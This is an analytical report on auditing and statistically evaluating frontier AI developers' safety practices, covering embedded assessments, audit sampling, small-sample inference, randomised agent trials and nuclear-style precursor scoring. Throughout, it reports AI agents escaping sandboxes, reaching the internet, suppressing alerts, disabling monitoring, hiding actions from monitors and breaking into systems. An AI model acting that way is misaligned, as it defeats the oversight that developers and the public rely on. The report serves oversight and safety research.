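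Fixed questions also encourage companies to write whatever earns the point. An older Transparency Index indicator rewarded any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as uninformative as "text generation". Disclosures can also become less informative as more companies make them. Earlier studies that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that cybersecurity risk disclosures in companies' financial filings were associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance on disclosing these risks in 2011, companies began to disclose them whether or not they were particularly exposed, so the disclosures became a weaker predictor of later breaches.

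A standard could reduce both problems by fixing the fields of the record while letting the list of practices change. Every entry would state the practice's scope, start date, exceptions and coverage, even if the practice had not been invented when the standard was written. Companies would find it harder to rely on stock phrases, because they would have to supply a number that someone could check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends combining clear disclosure standards with independent verification. Some of the report's contributors also worked on the Transparency Index, so the two are not independent endorsements of disclosure. But the report's case for verification is strong, because without verification a company that monitors 40% of its runs could report 92%.

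## Checking whether developers follow the practices they disclose

Outsiders usually know a safety practice only from the company's description of it, and staff may apply it differently or not at all. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats failures to implement agreed practices as a distinct type of problem, which more research into what the practices should be would not solve.

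### Checks that cannot reveal danger

A check is useful only if it could have exposed a failure. Rae and Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by what they learn from it about real problems. In one of their cases, GS Yuasa, which made the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, inspected and scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft within nine days. Investigators then found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show debris or wrinkles. They also took apart batteries already in service and found numerous defects.

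Further reviews did not help, because each relied on the one before. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. They accepted an estimate that a battery would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both failures occurred within the first 52,000. GS Yuasa based its belief that a fault in one cell would not spread to others on a single documented test, in which engineers drove a nail through a cell.

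Rae and Alexander studied four accidents in hindsight, so their work can't show how common probative blindness is. But an audit of an AI developer could easily fail in the same way. Suppose an auditor judges a company's monitoring by reading its list of alerts. OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A short list of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that they had switched off the monitor. The auditor could find out which by comparing the alerts with logs the agents cannot change, or by planting forbidden actions and counting how many trigger an alert.

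### Who can check, and what they can see

| Means of checking | Access | Independence | Who decides what to publish | Public findings by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before a release | Mainly the model | The developer chooses the testers | Often the testers, after the developer's review | Yes, mostly about models |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach | Transcripts, agents' messages and interviews | OpenAI set the scope | The investigators, subject to redactions | Yes |
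| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI approves the scope | The assessors, subject to redactions | None known |
| Embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Terms still open in October | Anthropic chooses and pays the first evaluator | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | None known |
| European Commission | Documents and models | Public authority | The Commission | None known |
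| US Federal Trade Commission | Information it demands from companies | Public authority | The agency | None known |
| California's attorney general | Answers to subpoenas | Public authority | The attorney general, through court filings | Untested allegations |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the employee can see | The employer can dismiss them | The employee, within legal limits | No systematic record |

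Tests before a release mostly produce evidence about the model rather than about the developer's practices. The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing arrangements at eight developers for models released in 2025. The longest continuous access an outside tester had was two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five weeks at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's testers could send the model prompts and read its answers but could not examine its internal workings, and the company's own staff wrote the reports. A tester with this access would not learn whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring alerts.

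Embedded evaluators could learn this, because they work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
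- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also publish findings.

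The access is narrower than Altman promised. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may have substantive conversations with. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge.

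Restrictions on publication could matter just as much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will examine at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an internal model, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about such models under these terms. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations are allowed to explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell whether an assessor found nothing or was unable to look.

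Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. Amodei had pledged in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control".

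Other US developers have made a vaguer promise. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

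Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual audits, but only from 2028. A registry of auditors, such as California's, may help developers find an auditor, but it provides no evidence about any developer's conduct.

### What regulators and employees can reveal

Public authorities can investigate a developer without its permission. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models and can evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies that give incomplete or misleading answers. It requested information that month but does not appear to have published any findings. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*) but has not published findings either.

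California's attorney general has obtained more information, though less than he asked for. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the figure is right, only a small fraction of the incidents have been described publicly.

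Employees can see things that assessors and regulators don't know to ask about. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but if other employees believe the two, they will probably tell embedded assessors less.

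California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger. The law does not list outside evaluators among those it protects. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on these reports every year from 2027. Such reports can reveal that a developer does not follow a practice it disclosed. Like pilots' reports to NASA, however, they cannot show how often practices fail.

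### What an audit must record

Researchers learn almost nothing from an auditor's statement that a company's controls "appear adequate." They need to know which items the auditor could have checked, how many the auditor did check, how the auditor chose and tested them, and what failures the auditor found.

Suppose a developer requires staff to confirm, before each training run starts, that it has no internet access. The developer made 2,000 runs last year, and an auditor examines the network records for 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no lapse. The 95% upper bound on the lapse rate is then about 5%, because if staff had skipped the check in 5% of all runs, a random sample of 60 would have contained no lapse slightly less than 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with as many as 100 unchecked runs. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would have to examine about 300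 runs without finding a lapse.

If the auditor instead finds three lapses in the 60 runs, the estimated lapse rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The report should also describe the three lapses. If they all happened in one team during the week before a release, the developer has a specific problem to fix, and researchers can check whether deadlines lead to lapses elsewhere.

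This calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every lapse. If the network records reveal only half of them, the upper bound for a clean sample of 60 doubles to about 10%. If they reveal none, the auditor is in the same position as GS Yuasa with its scanners, and no sample is large enough to justify confidence. Auditors should therefore test their method on known lapses and publish how many it detects.

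The bound also applies only to the runs on the list the auditor sampled from. All four known break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in evaluations that an outside partner had built. If a developer left its partners' runs off the list, an auditor could truthfully report finding no lapses and still miss the most dangerous ones.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. One claim in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute this, but no sample of records can fully verify it. If Apollo finds no attempts, its report will be more useful if it states how many records it searched and the highest rate of attempts it could have missed.

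GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuously assessing how developers monitor their internal agents, what they permit those agents to do, and how well their models follow human intentions, with detailed reports at least every three months. If each report measured compliance in the same way, researchers could see when compliance declined, which a single six-week visit cannot show.

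### Objections to audits, and replies

Auditors may depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce may still have a reason not to offend OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and has not yet settled the terms of a larger assessment planned for 2027.

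There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could copy this design for AI, although few organisations can currently audit a frontier developer, and rechecking an auditor's findings about a lapse in monitoring is harder than remeasuring emissions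 from a chimney.

Developers also object that outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets or carry them to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. GovAI replies that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Transluce's staff, for example, will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. These controls address much of the worry about theft, but they don't resolve the dispute over publication, because the details a company considers secret are often the ones readers need to judge a risk. An employee who sits in on interviews may also discourage colleagues from speaking openly.

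The most serious objection is that a company can comply perfectly with a practice that does no good. Rae and Alexander describe an Australian home insulation programme in which early auditors looked mainly for fraud, mostly by examining paperwork, and inspected fewer than 1% of installations. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, all in cases involving poor training and supervision, and better compliance with the audited rules would not have prevented their deaths.

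Without a compliance audit, researchers may misjudge a practice's effect, although an audit cannot itself show that the practice prevents accidents. Suppose the internet check halves the incident rate in runs where staff perform it, but they do so in only 40% of runs. If those runs are otherwise as dangerous as the rest, the developer's overall incident rate falls by 20%. A researcher who assumed that staff always followed the written policy would conclude that performing the check prevents a fifth of incidents rather than half.

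## Comparing practices when there are only a few developers

After an audit shows that staff follow a practice, researchers still need to know whether it makes incidents less likely. The effect of the practice is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the developer's incident rate with the practice and Y₀ is the rate the same developer would have had over the same months without it. If a developer checks every training run for internet access, researchers can observe only Y₁. They have to estimate Y₀ from a substitute, such as other developers, the same developer's past, or agent runs without the check.

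### Why adopters differ from other developers

Suppose three developers isolate their agents from the internet and three do not. The two groups probably also differ in capability, scale, customers and monitoring, all of which would confound a comparison between them.

Developers tend to add safeguards as their models improve, but more capable agents also find more ways around safeguards, so the companies with the strictest isolation may also have the most escapes. Dividing incidents by agent runs corrects for the number of opportunities but not for other effects of scale. For example, a company that runs a thousand agents side by side may also let them cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Companies also serve different customers, and an agent with access to a bank's systems can do more damage than one that helps with homework. As with the incident databases, better monitoring can make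 a company look more dangerous by catching more incidents.

Researchers often adjust for confounders with a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. This cannot work with six developers. A regression with a baseline, the practice and these four confounders has six unknowns, so it would normally fit any six incident rates perfectly. Because the fit would be perfect whether or not the estimate was accurate, researchers could not use it to judge the estimate.

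The timing of a change can also mislead, because developers often tighten their safeguards after a bad month. A developer that averages one incident a month might adopt a new practice after a month with four. If incidents occur independently, there is a 98% chance that the next month will have fewer than four because of regression to the mean, even if the practice does nothing.

### How much six developers can show

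Even without any confounders, six developers provide very little data. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Isolates its agents | Incidents per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 5 |
| 4 | No | 4 |
| 5 | No | 7 |
| 6 | No | 9 |

The adopters average 3.3 incidents and the others 6.7, so isolation seems to halve the rate. An exact permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. If isolation had no effect, each developer would have had the same rate in either group, so we can reassign the labels and recalculate the difference. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) calls the reassigned labels "placebo treatments".

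There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six. In two of them, the chosen three average 3.3 incidents or fewer, so the one-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10.

The smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05, and it occurs only if the three adopters have the three lowest rates. For a test that also allows for the practice making things worse, the minimum is 0.10. More months of data would make each developer's rate more precise but would not lower these minimums, because there would still be only 20 ways to assign the labels.

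The test will therefore miss most practices that work. If incident rates vary widely between developers (following an exponential distribution) and a practice halves them, the three adopters will have the three lowest rates only about 15% of the time. With a single adopter among six developers, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 6, or 0.17. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) calculates that a single adopter must be compared with about 20 others for this kind of test to reach the usual 5% level.

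Standard statistical tests may seem to avoid this limit only because they underestimate the uncertainty. Alvarez and colleagues simulated data in which the treatment had no effect, with 100 untreated units. A common test that should falsely detect an effect 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% with five.

Adding developers quickly lowers the smallest possible p-value. With four adopters among eight developers, there are 70 possible assignments and the smallest p-value is 0.014. But the seventh and eighth developers will probably have weaker models and fewer agents than the first six, which reintroduces the confounders. The permutation test also treats every assignment as equally likely, but developers choose their own practices, so even a very small p-value would be evidence against chance but not against confounding.

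### Comparing changes over time

Researchers can remove the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as one having riskier customers, by comparing how their incident rates change. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) describes the simplest version, difference-in-differences. In this method, researchers subtract the change in unaffected groups from the change in the group that had the intervention, over the same period.

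The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the adopter's rate would have changed as much as the others' did if it had not adopted the practice. The result can depend on whether that change is measured as a difference or as a proportion. For example, developer G's rate might fall from 8 to 5 incidents per 10,000 runs after it adopts a practice, while the other developers' average rate falls from 4 to 2. If G's rate would also have fallen by two without the practice, it would have reached 6, so the practice seems to have prevented one incident per 10,000 runs. If G's rate would have halved, as the others' average did, it would have reached 4, so the practice seems to have caused one extra incident per 10,000 runs. We can't tell which assumption is right from only two points in time.

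With a longer record, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other developers that matches the adopter's past. For example, 60% of developer H's rate plus 40% of developer I's might have matched G's closely for two years. The estimated effect is the gap between G and this average after G adopts the practice. This assumes that the average would have kept matching G's rate if G had not adopted the practice, which is doubtful if any of the three releases a new model. If G had the highest rate, no ordinary weighted average of the others could match it.

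An interrupted time series uses only the adopter's own history. Researchers project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. They must assume that the trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting incidents changed at the same time. Alvarez and colleagues explain that methods relying on a single unit's past typically need many periods before the change and random variation that behaves the same way throughout. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so they rarely have such a record. Counting incidents weekly instead of monthly gives more periods, but most of them will contain no incidents.

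Methods that estimate uncertainty from other companies' data have a different weakness. They usually depend on the assumption that the adopter's rate varies about as much as the other companies' rates. Alvarez and colleagues warn that one such method finds false effects too often when the treated unit is relatively small, because averages over smaller populations vary more. The same problem would arise if the adopter had relatively few agent runs.

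### Candidates for natural experiments

A natural experiment is a change in practice that researchers did not arrange but can use to estimate its effect. State laws might provide one, because developers do not choose when they take effect. However, California's SB 53 applied to all the leading developers when it came into force on 1 January 2026, so there is no comparable company outside it. Developers could also prepare in advance, so their practices may have changed before that date, and there is no reliable count of incidents from before the law. The law's penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers differ from these in most relevant respects, which makes them a poor comparison group.

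New York's law, in force from January 2027, differs mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, so researchers should look first for an effect on how quickly developers report. They could measure this if both states asked developers when they discovered each incident.

OpenAI's pauses in training have clearer dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the company's latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to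 Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

We can learn almost nothing from a pause this short by itself. If a developer averages one incident a month and the pause changes nothing, there is still a 61% chance of no incidents in half a month and about a 70% chance of none in 11 days. The chance falls to 5% only over three months. A pause also reduces the number of runs, so fewer incidents would not show that the remaining runs had become safer.

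It is better to compare the periods before and after a pause, because OpenAI used both pauses to strengthen its safeguards. But at one incident a month, detecting a halving of the rate with 80% probability would take nearly four years of records on each side of the pause. In August, OpenAI also made several changes at once: it isolated risky workloads more strictly, removed shared services and reduced standing access rights. If incidents fell, no outsider could tell which of these changes had reduced them.

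They also could not simply compare incident counts from before and after the pause, because OpenAI changed its monitoring too. Before the Hugging Face breach, it did not monitor all training and other runs in which models used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same behaviour was therefore more likely to be recorded after the pause. OpenAI could partly correct for this by running its new monitoring software on old transcripts, but some of the new detectors inspect a model's internal activity, which transcripts do not contain.

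Detection may also have remained imperfect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced the August safeguards, so they were not yet enough to keep every agent offline. They may still have had an effect, since there might have been several escapes without them.

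Anthropic changed its policy in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Only one developer made this change, so with five others for comparison the p-value cannot fall below 0.17. It is also unclear how much Anthropic's conduct changed. Dropping the pledge could affect incidents only if Anthropic then continued development when it would have paused under the old policy, and there is no public evidence that this happened. In July, without the pledge, Anthropic still stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began searching for break-ins.

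Developers sometimes release nearly the same model with different safeguards, and comparing those versions removes most of the difference in capability. In September 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests and, according to Axios, limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. But the two versions have different users. Security testers ask a model to break into systems as part of their job, so they may well record more incidents than ordinary customers even if the additional safeguards do nothing. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, a developer would have to give both versions the same tasks or randomly assign them to similar customers.

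### Why developers are not independent

Developers share staff, contractors and ideas, but all these comparisons treat them as separate cases. An engineer who changes companies brings along the old employer's methods and blind spots. A contractor can make the same mistake for several clients, as could have happened with the evaluation partner behind Anthropic's four break-ins.

Links between developers, such as a shared contractor, reduce the amount of evidence. Suppose six developers form three pairs, each pair shares a contractor, and one contractor persuades both its clients to adopt a practice. Researchers who ignored the pairs would count 15 ways to choose two adopters from six, and could report a p-value as low as 0.067. But if the contractors make the decision, only three assignments are possible, one for each pair, and the smallest correct p-value is 0.33.

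When rivals copy an effective practice, comparing developers understates its effect. If the practice cuts one developer's rate from 10 to 5, and partial copying cuts its rivals' rates from 10 to 7, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 2 instead of 5. Developers do respond to one another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators.

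A problem that affects all developers equally distorts a comparison less, because it raises the rates of both adopters and non-adopters. For example, in October OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could expose many companies at once. The flaw would distort the comparison only if some developers were more exposed than others or fixed it sooner.

### Randomising agent runs

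A developer can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning a safeguard to some of its agent runs instead of comparing companies. Capability, customers and the date then differ only by chance between runs with the safeguard and runs without it.

Suppose there are 10,000 runs in each group, and agents break a rule in 1% of runs without the safeguard and 0.7% of runs with it. That is 100 incidents against 70. Pooling the groups gives an average rate p of 0.85%, and the usual test statistic is

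z = (0.010 − 0.007) ÷ √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ 10,000) ≈ 2.3

If the safeguard did nothing, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.05 to 0.55 percentage points, so the safeguard probably helps, but its benefit could be very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, a developer would need about 14,700 runs in each group.

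The calculation assumes that runs do not affect one another, which was false of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An agent without the safeguard could open a way out of its environment and leave instructions for agents that have the safeguard. To prevent this, the developer can divide the agents into batches isolated from one another and randomly assign the safeguard to whole batches. This makes the estimate less precise. With 100 batches of 100 runs in each group, a correlation of only 0.01 between runs in the same batch would reduce z from 2.3 to about 1.6, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

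The developer also has to count incidents the same way in both groups. If the safeguard itself records violations, the protected group may appear to have more of them. A developer should not remove a barrier that protects outsiders just to create a comparison group. It can instead run both groups inside a sealed environment with simulated targets, or keep the existing barriers everywhere and add a new one to half the runs.

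Some published work tests safeguards on otherwise unchanged agents. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a separate program can rewrite an agent's written reasoning before the agent chooses its next action. The paper offers no formal guarantee that this makes the whole run safer, because one changed thought can alter everything the agent does afterwards. The benefit depends on the agent and the environment, so the researchers measure it. They also assess whether the agent remains helpful, which matters because staff are more likely to switch off a safeguard that blocks legitimate work.

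*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests training methods that AI agents developed to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and also worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for applying results to the next model. But both papers evaluate technical measures, so neither can show whether a developer would apply those measures consistently or respond when they failed.

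OpenAI similarly tested its own barriers before resuming training in October, by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI could turn such an exercise into an experiment by randomly assigning the same agents to copies of the old and repaired environments, and publishing the number of attempts and escapes in each.

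Developers can even randomise some of the work people do. Suppose a developer plants 400 known violations among its monitoring alerts and sends half of them to one reviewer and half to two. If single reviewers catch 140 of 200 and pairs catch 170 of 200, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The developer could also randomise the order in which research teams receive a new safeguard. OpenAI upgraded its workloads one at a time after the breach, but gave priority to safety and alignment work and kept many others paused until they were ready. Randomising the order among similar low-risk workloads that could safely continue in the meantime would have created a comparison group.

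These results apply to the model, tasks and staff in the trial, not to the company's culture or to rare decisions by senior managers, such as whether to delay a release. They also don't show whether small violations in a test predict a catastrophe.

### Learning from single cases

Researchers can study decisions of this kind by looking closely at one case. Process tracing tests competing explanations of a single event against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group sees the method's advantage in assessing measures that are hard to quantify. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* distinguishes four tests, which the table applies to an invented claim that a new network block prevented a break-in.

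| Test | Example of evidence | If the evidence is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Recorded escapes fell after the developer installed the block | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The block was on, and an agent tried to get out | Still possible | Practically ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A log shows the block rejecting a method that had worked before | Much more likely | Only slightly less likely |
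| Doubly definitive | In a replay, the agent gets out without the block and fails with it | Confirmed for this case | Practically ruled out |

Evidence is stronger the more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the block prevented the break-in. If the block prevented it, there is an 80% chance that the rejected attempt would appear in the log. If something else prevented it, the chance is 10%. Finding the entry would then raise the probability that the block prevented the break-in to 89%. Even a dramatic entry would leave that probability at 50% if it were equally likely under both explanations.

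Dropping the pause pledge in February 2026 does not explain Anthropic's break-ins, because the earliest happened in January. This is a hoop test, which rejects an explanation that fails a necessary condition. The misunderstanding about internet access explains the three July disclosures much better, and has no evident connection to the pledge.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers two strategies for organisations that have very little history to learn from. One is to examine a rare event in much greater detail. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach did this. It covered one incident, but the transcripts recorded the choices of hundreds of agents at many points. The other is to simulate experience, which for an AI developer could mean replaying an incident with one condition changed.

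March and colleagues do not claim that these methods always produce valid knowledge. An organisation also has to agree on what happened, and may settle on an interpretation because its members can accept it. Different interpretations can point to different remedies, as the two August reports on the Hugging Face breach did. A company that investigates itself may find it easiest to agree on the interpretation that requires the least change to its management, so researchers should test the others just as thoroughly.

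Process tracing could also show why the warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 had so little effect. Staff may not have understood what the notes on the server meant, they may have understood but lacked the authority to stop the test, or they may not have wanted to miss a deadline. Messages and interviews could distinguish between these explanations. If the staff on call had asked for permission to stop and a manager had refused, better training in recognising warnings would not have helped, but a rule letting them stop a test on their own might have.

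## Measuring precursors in place of catastrophes

A close study of one incident can explain why a safeguard failed, but it can't show whether the risk of a catastrophe is rising or falling. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal a trend, so researchers have to count precursors, the events that could lead to one. Nuclear regulators have done this since 1979. They estimate how likely each event was to end in an accident, so that serious near misses count for more than trivial ones.

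### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its method accident sequence precursor analysis. Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator works, and the reactor comes to no harm. The analysis has four steps:

1. The plant reports the event, and analysts check whether it could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats.
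2. They place the event in an event tree, a diagram of what could have happened next. At each branch, a safeguard either works or fails.
3. They calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They treat the broken generator as failed. But they give the safeguards that worked their ordinary failure probabilities, as if nobody yet knew the outcome.
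4. They compare the result with published thresholds. An event with a probability of at least one in a million is a precursor. At one in 1,000 it is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

Some invented figures show the calculation. If the second generator fails (probability 0.05), the plant depends on a steam-driven pump. The core overheats if the pump also fails (0.05) and staff don't restore power within an hour (0.4), which gives 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.001. It also overheats if the pump works (0.95) but staff don't restore power before the plant's batteries run out (0.02), which gives 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.02, or just under 0.001. The total is about 0.002, so this storm was a significant precursor even though it did no damage.

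The method also covers faults discovered before any event has tested them. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC estimated the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

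### From scores to an accident rate

Adding up the scores and dividing by the exposure gives a rough accident rate:

estimated accident rate = sum of conditional probabilities ÷ exposure

For nuclear plants, the exposure is the number of reactor-years. The first NRC study of this kind covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Industry reviewers examined the same events and estimated a much lower rate, partly because they thought operators were more likely to recover. They mostly agreed with the NRC about what had happened in these events, but disagreed about how likely the events were to have led to core damage.

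The sum can also count the same risk twice. Suppose two independent barriers keep agents off the internet, each fails in one run in 100, and an accident requires both to fail in the same run. In 10,000 runs, we would expect one accident. Analysts would see about 100 failures of each barrier and score each failure at 0.01, the chance that the other barrier fails too. Those scores add up to two accidents, twice the expected number. Analysts can avoid this by scoring only the first barrier's failures, but they have to know how the barriers work together to spot the problem.

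### The same sum for AI developers

Suppose AI developers have three near misses in ten developer-years. In the worst, agents steal the passwords to a power company's control systems, and an engineer happens to notice. Analysts estimate a 0.1 chance that this would have ended in catastrophe. They estimate a 0.01 chance for the second, in which agents get online but a firewall stops them from going further, and a 0.001 chance for the third, in which an agent tries one blocked address and gives up. The estimated rate is (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001) ÷ 10, or about 0.011 catastrophes per developer-year.

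The first near miss accounts for 90% of that figure, so the estimate depends heavily on its score of 0.1. The analysts might have reached that score by assuming a 0.5 chance that the agents would use the passwords, a 0.5 chance that nobody would stop them in time, and a 0.4 chance that the damage would be catastrophic. The correct score would be 0.0125 if each guess were twice the true value, and 0.8 if each were half. With errors of that size, the estimated rate could be anywhere from about one catastrophe in 425 developer-years to one in 12.

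No validated event tree exists that could narrow this range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why nuclear methods are hard to transfer. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers and combine the known failure rates of these parts. A neural network doesn't divide up like this, there is little failure history, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the event tree. Multiplying the failure probabilities of successive barriers is also riskier for AI than for equipment such as pumps, because an agent that has beaten one barrier has shown some of the ability it needs to beat the next.

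Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but they make the sum of little use for detecting whether a new safeguard has halved the risk.

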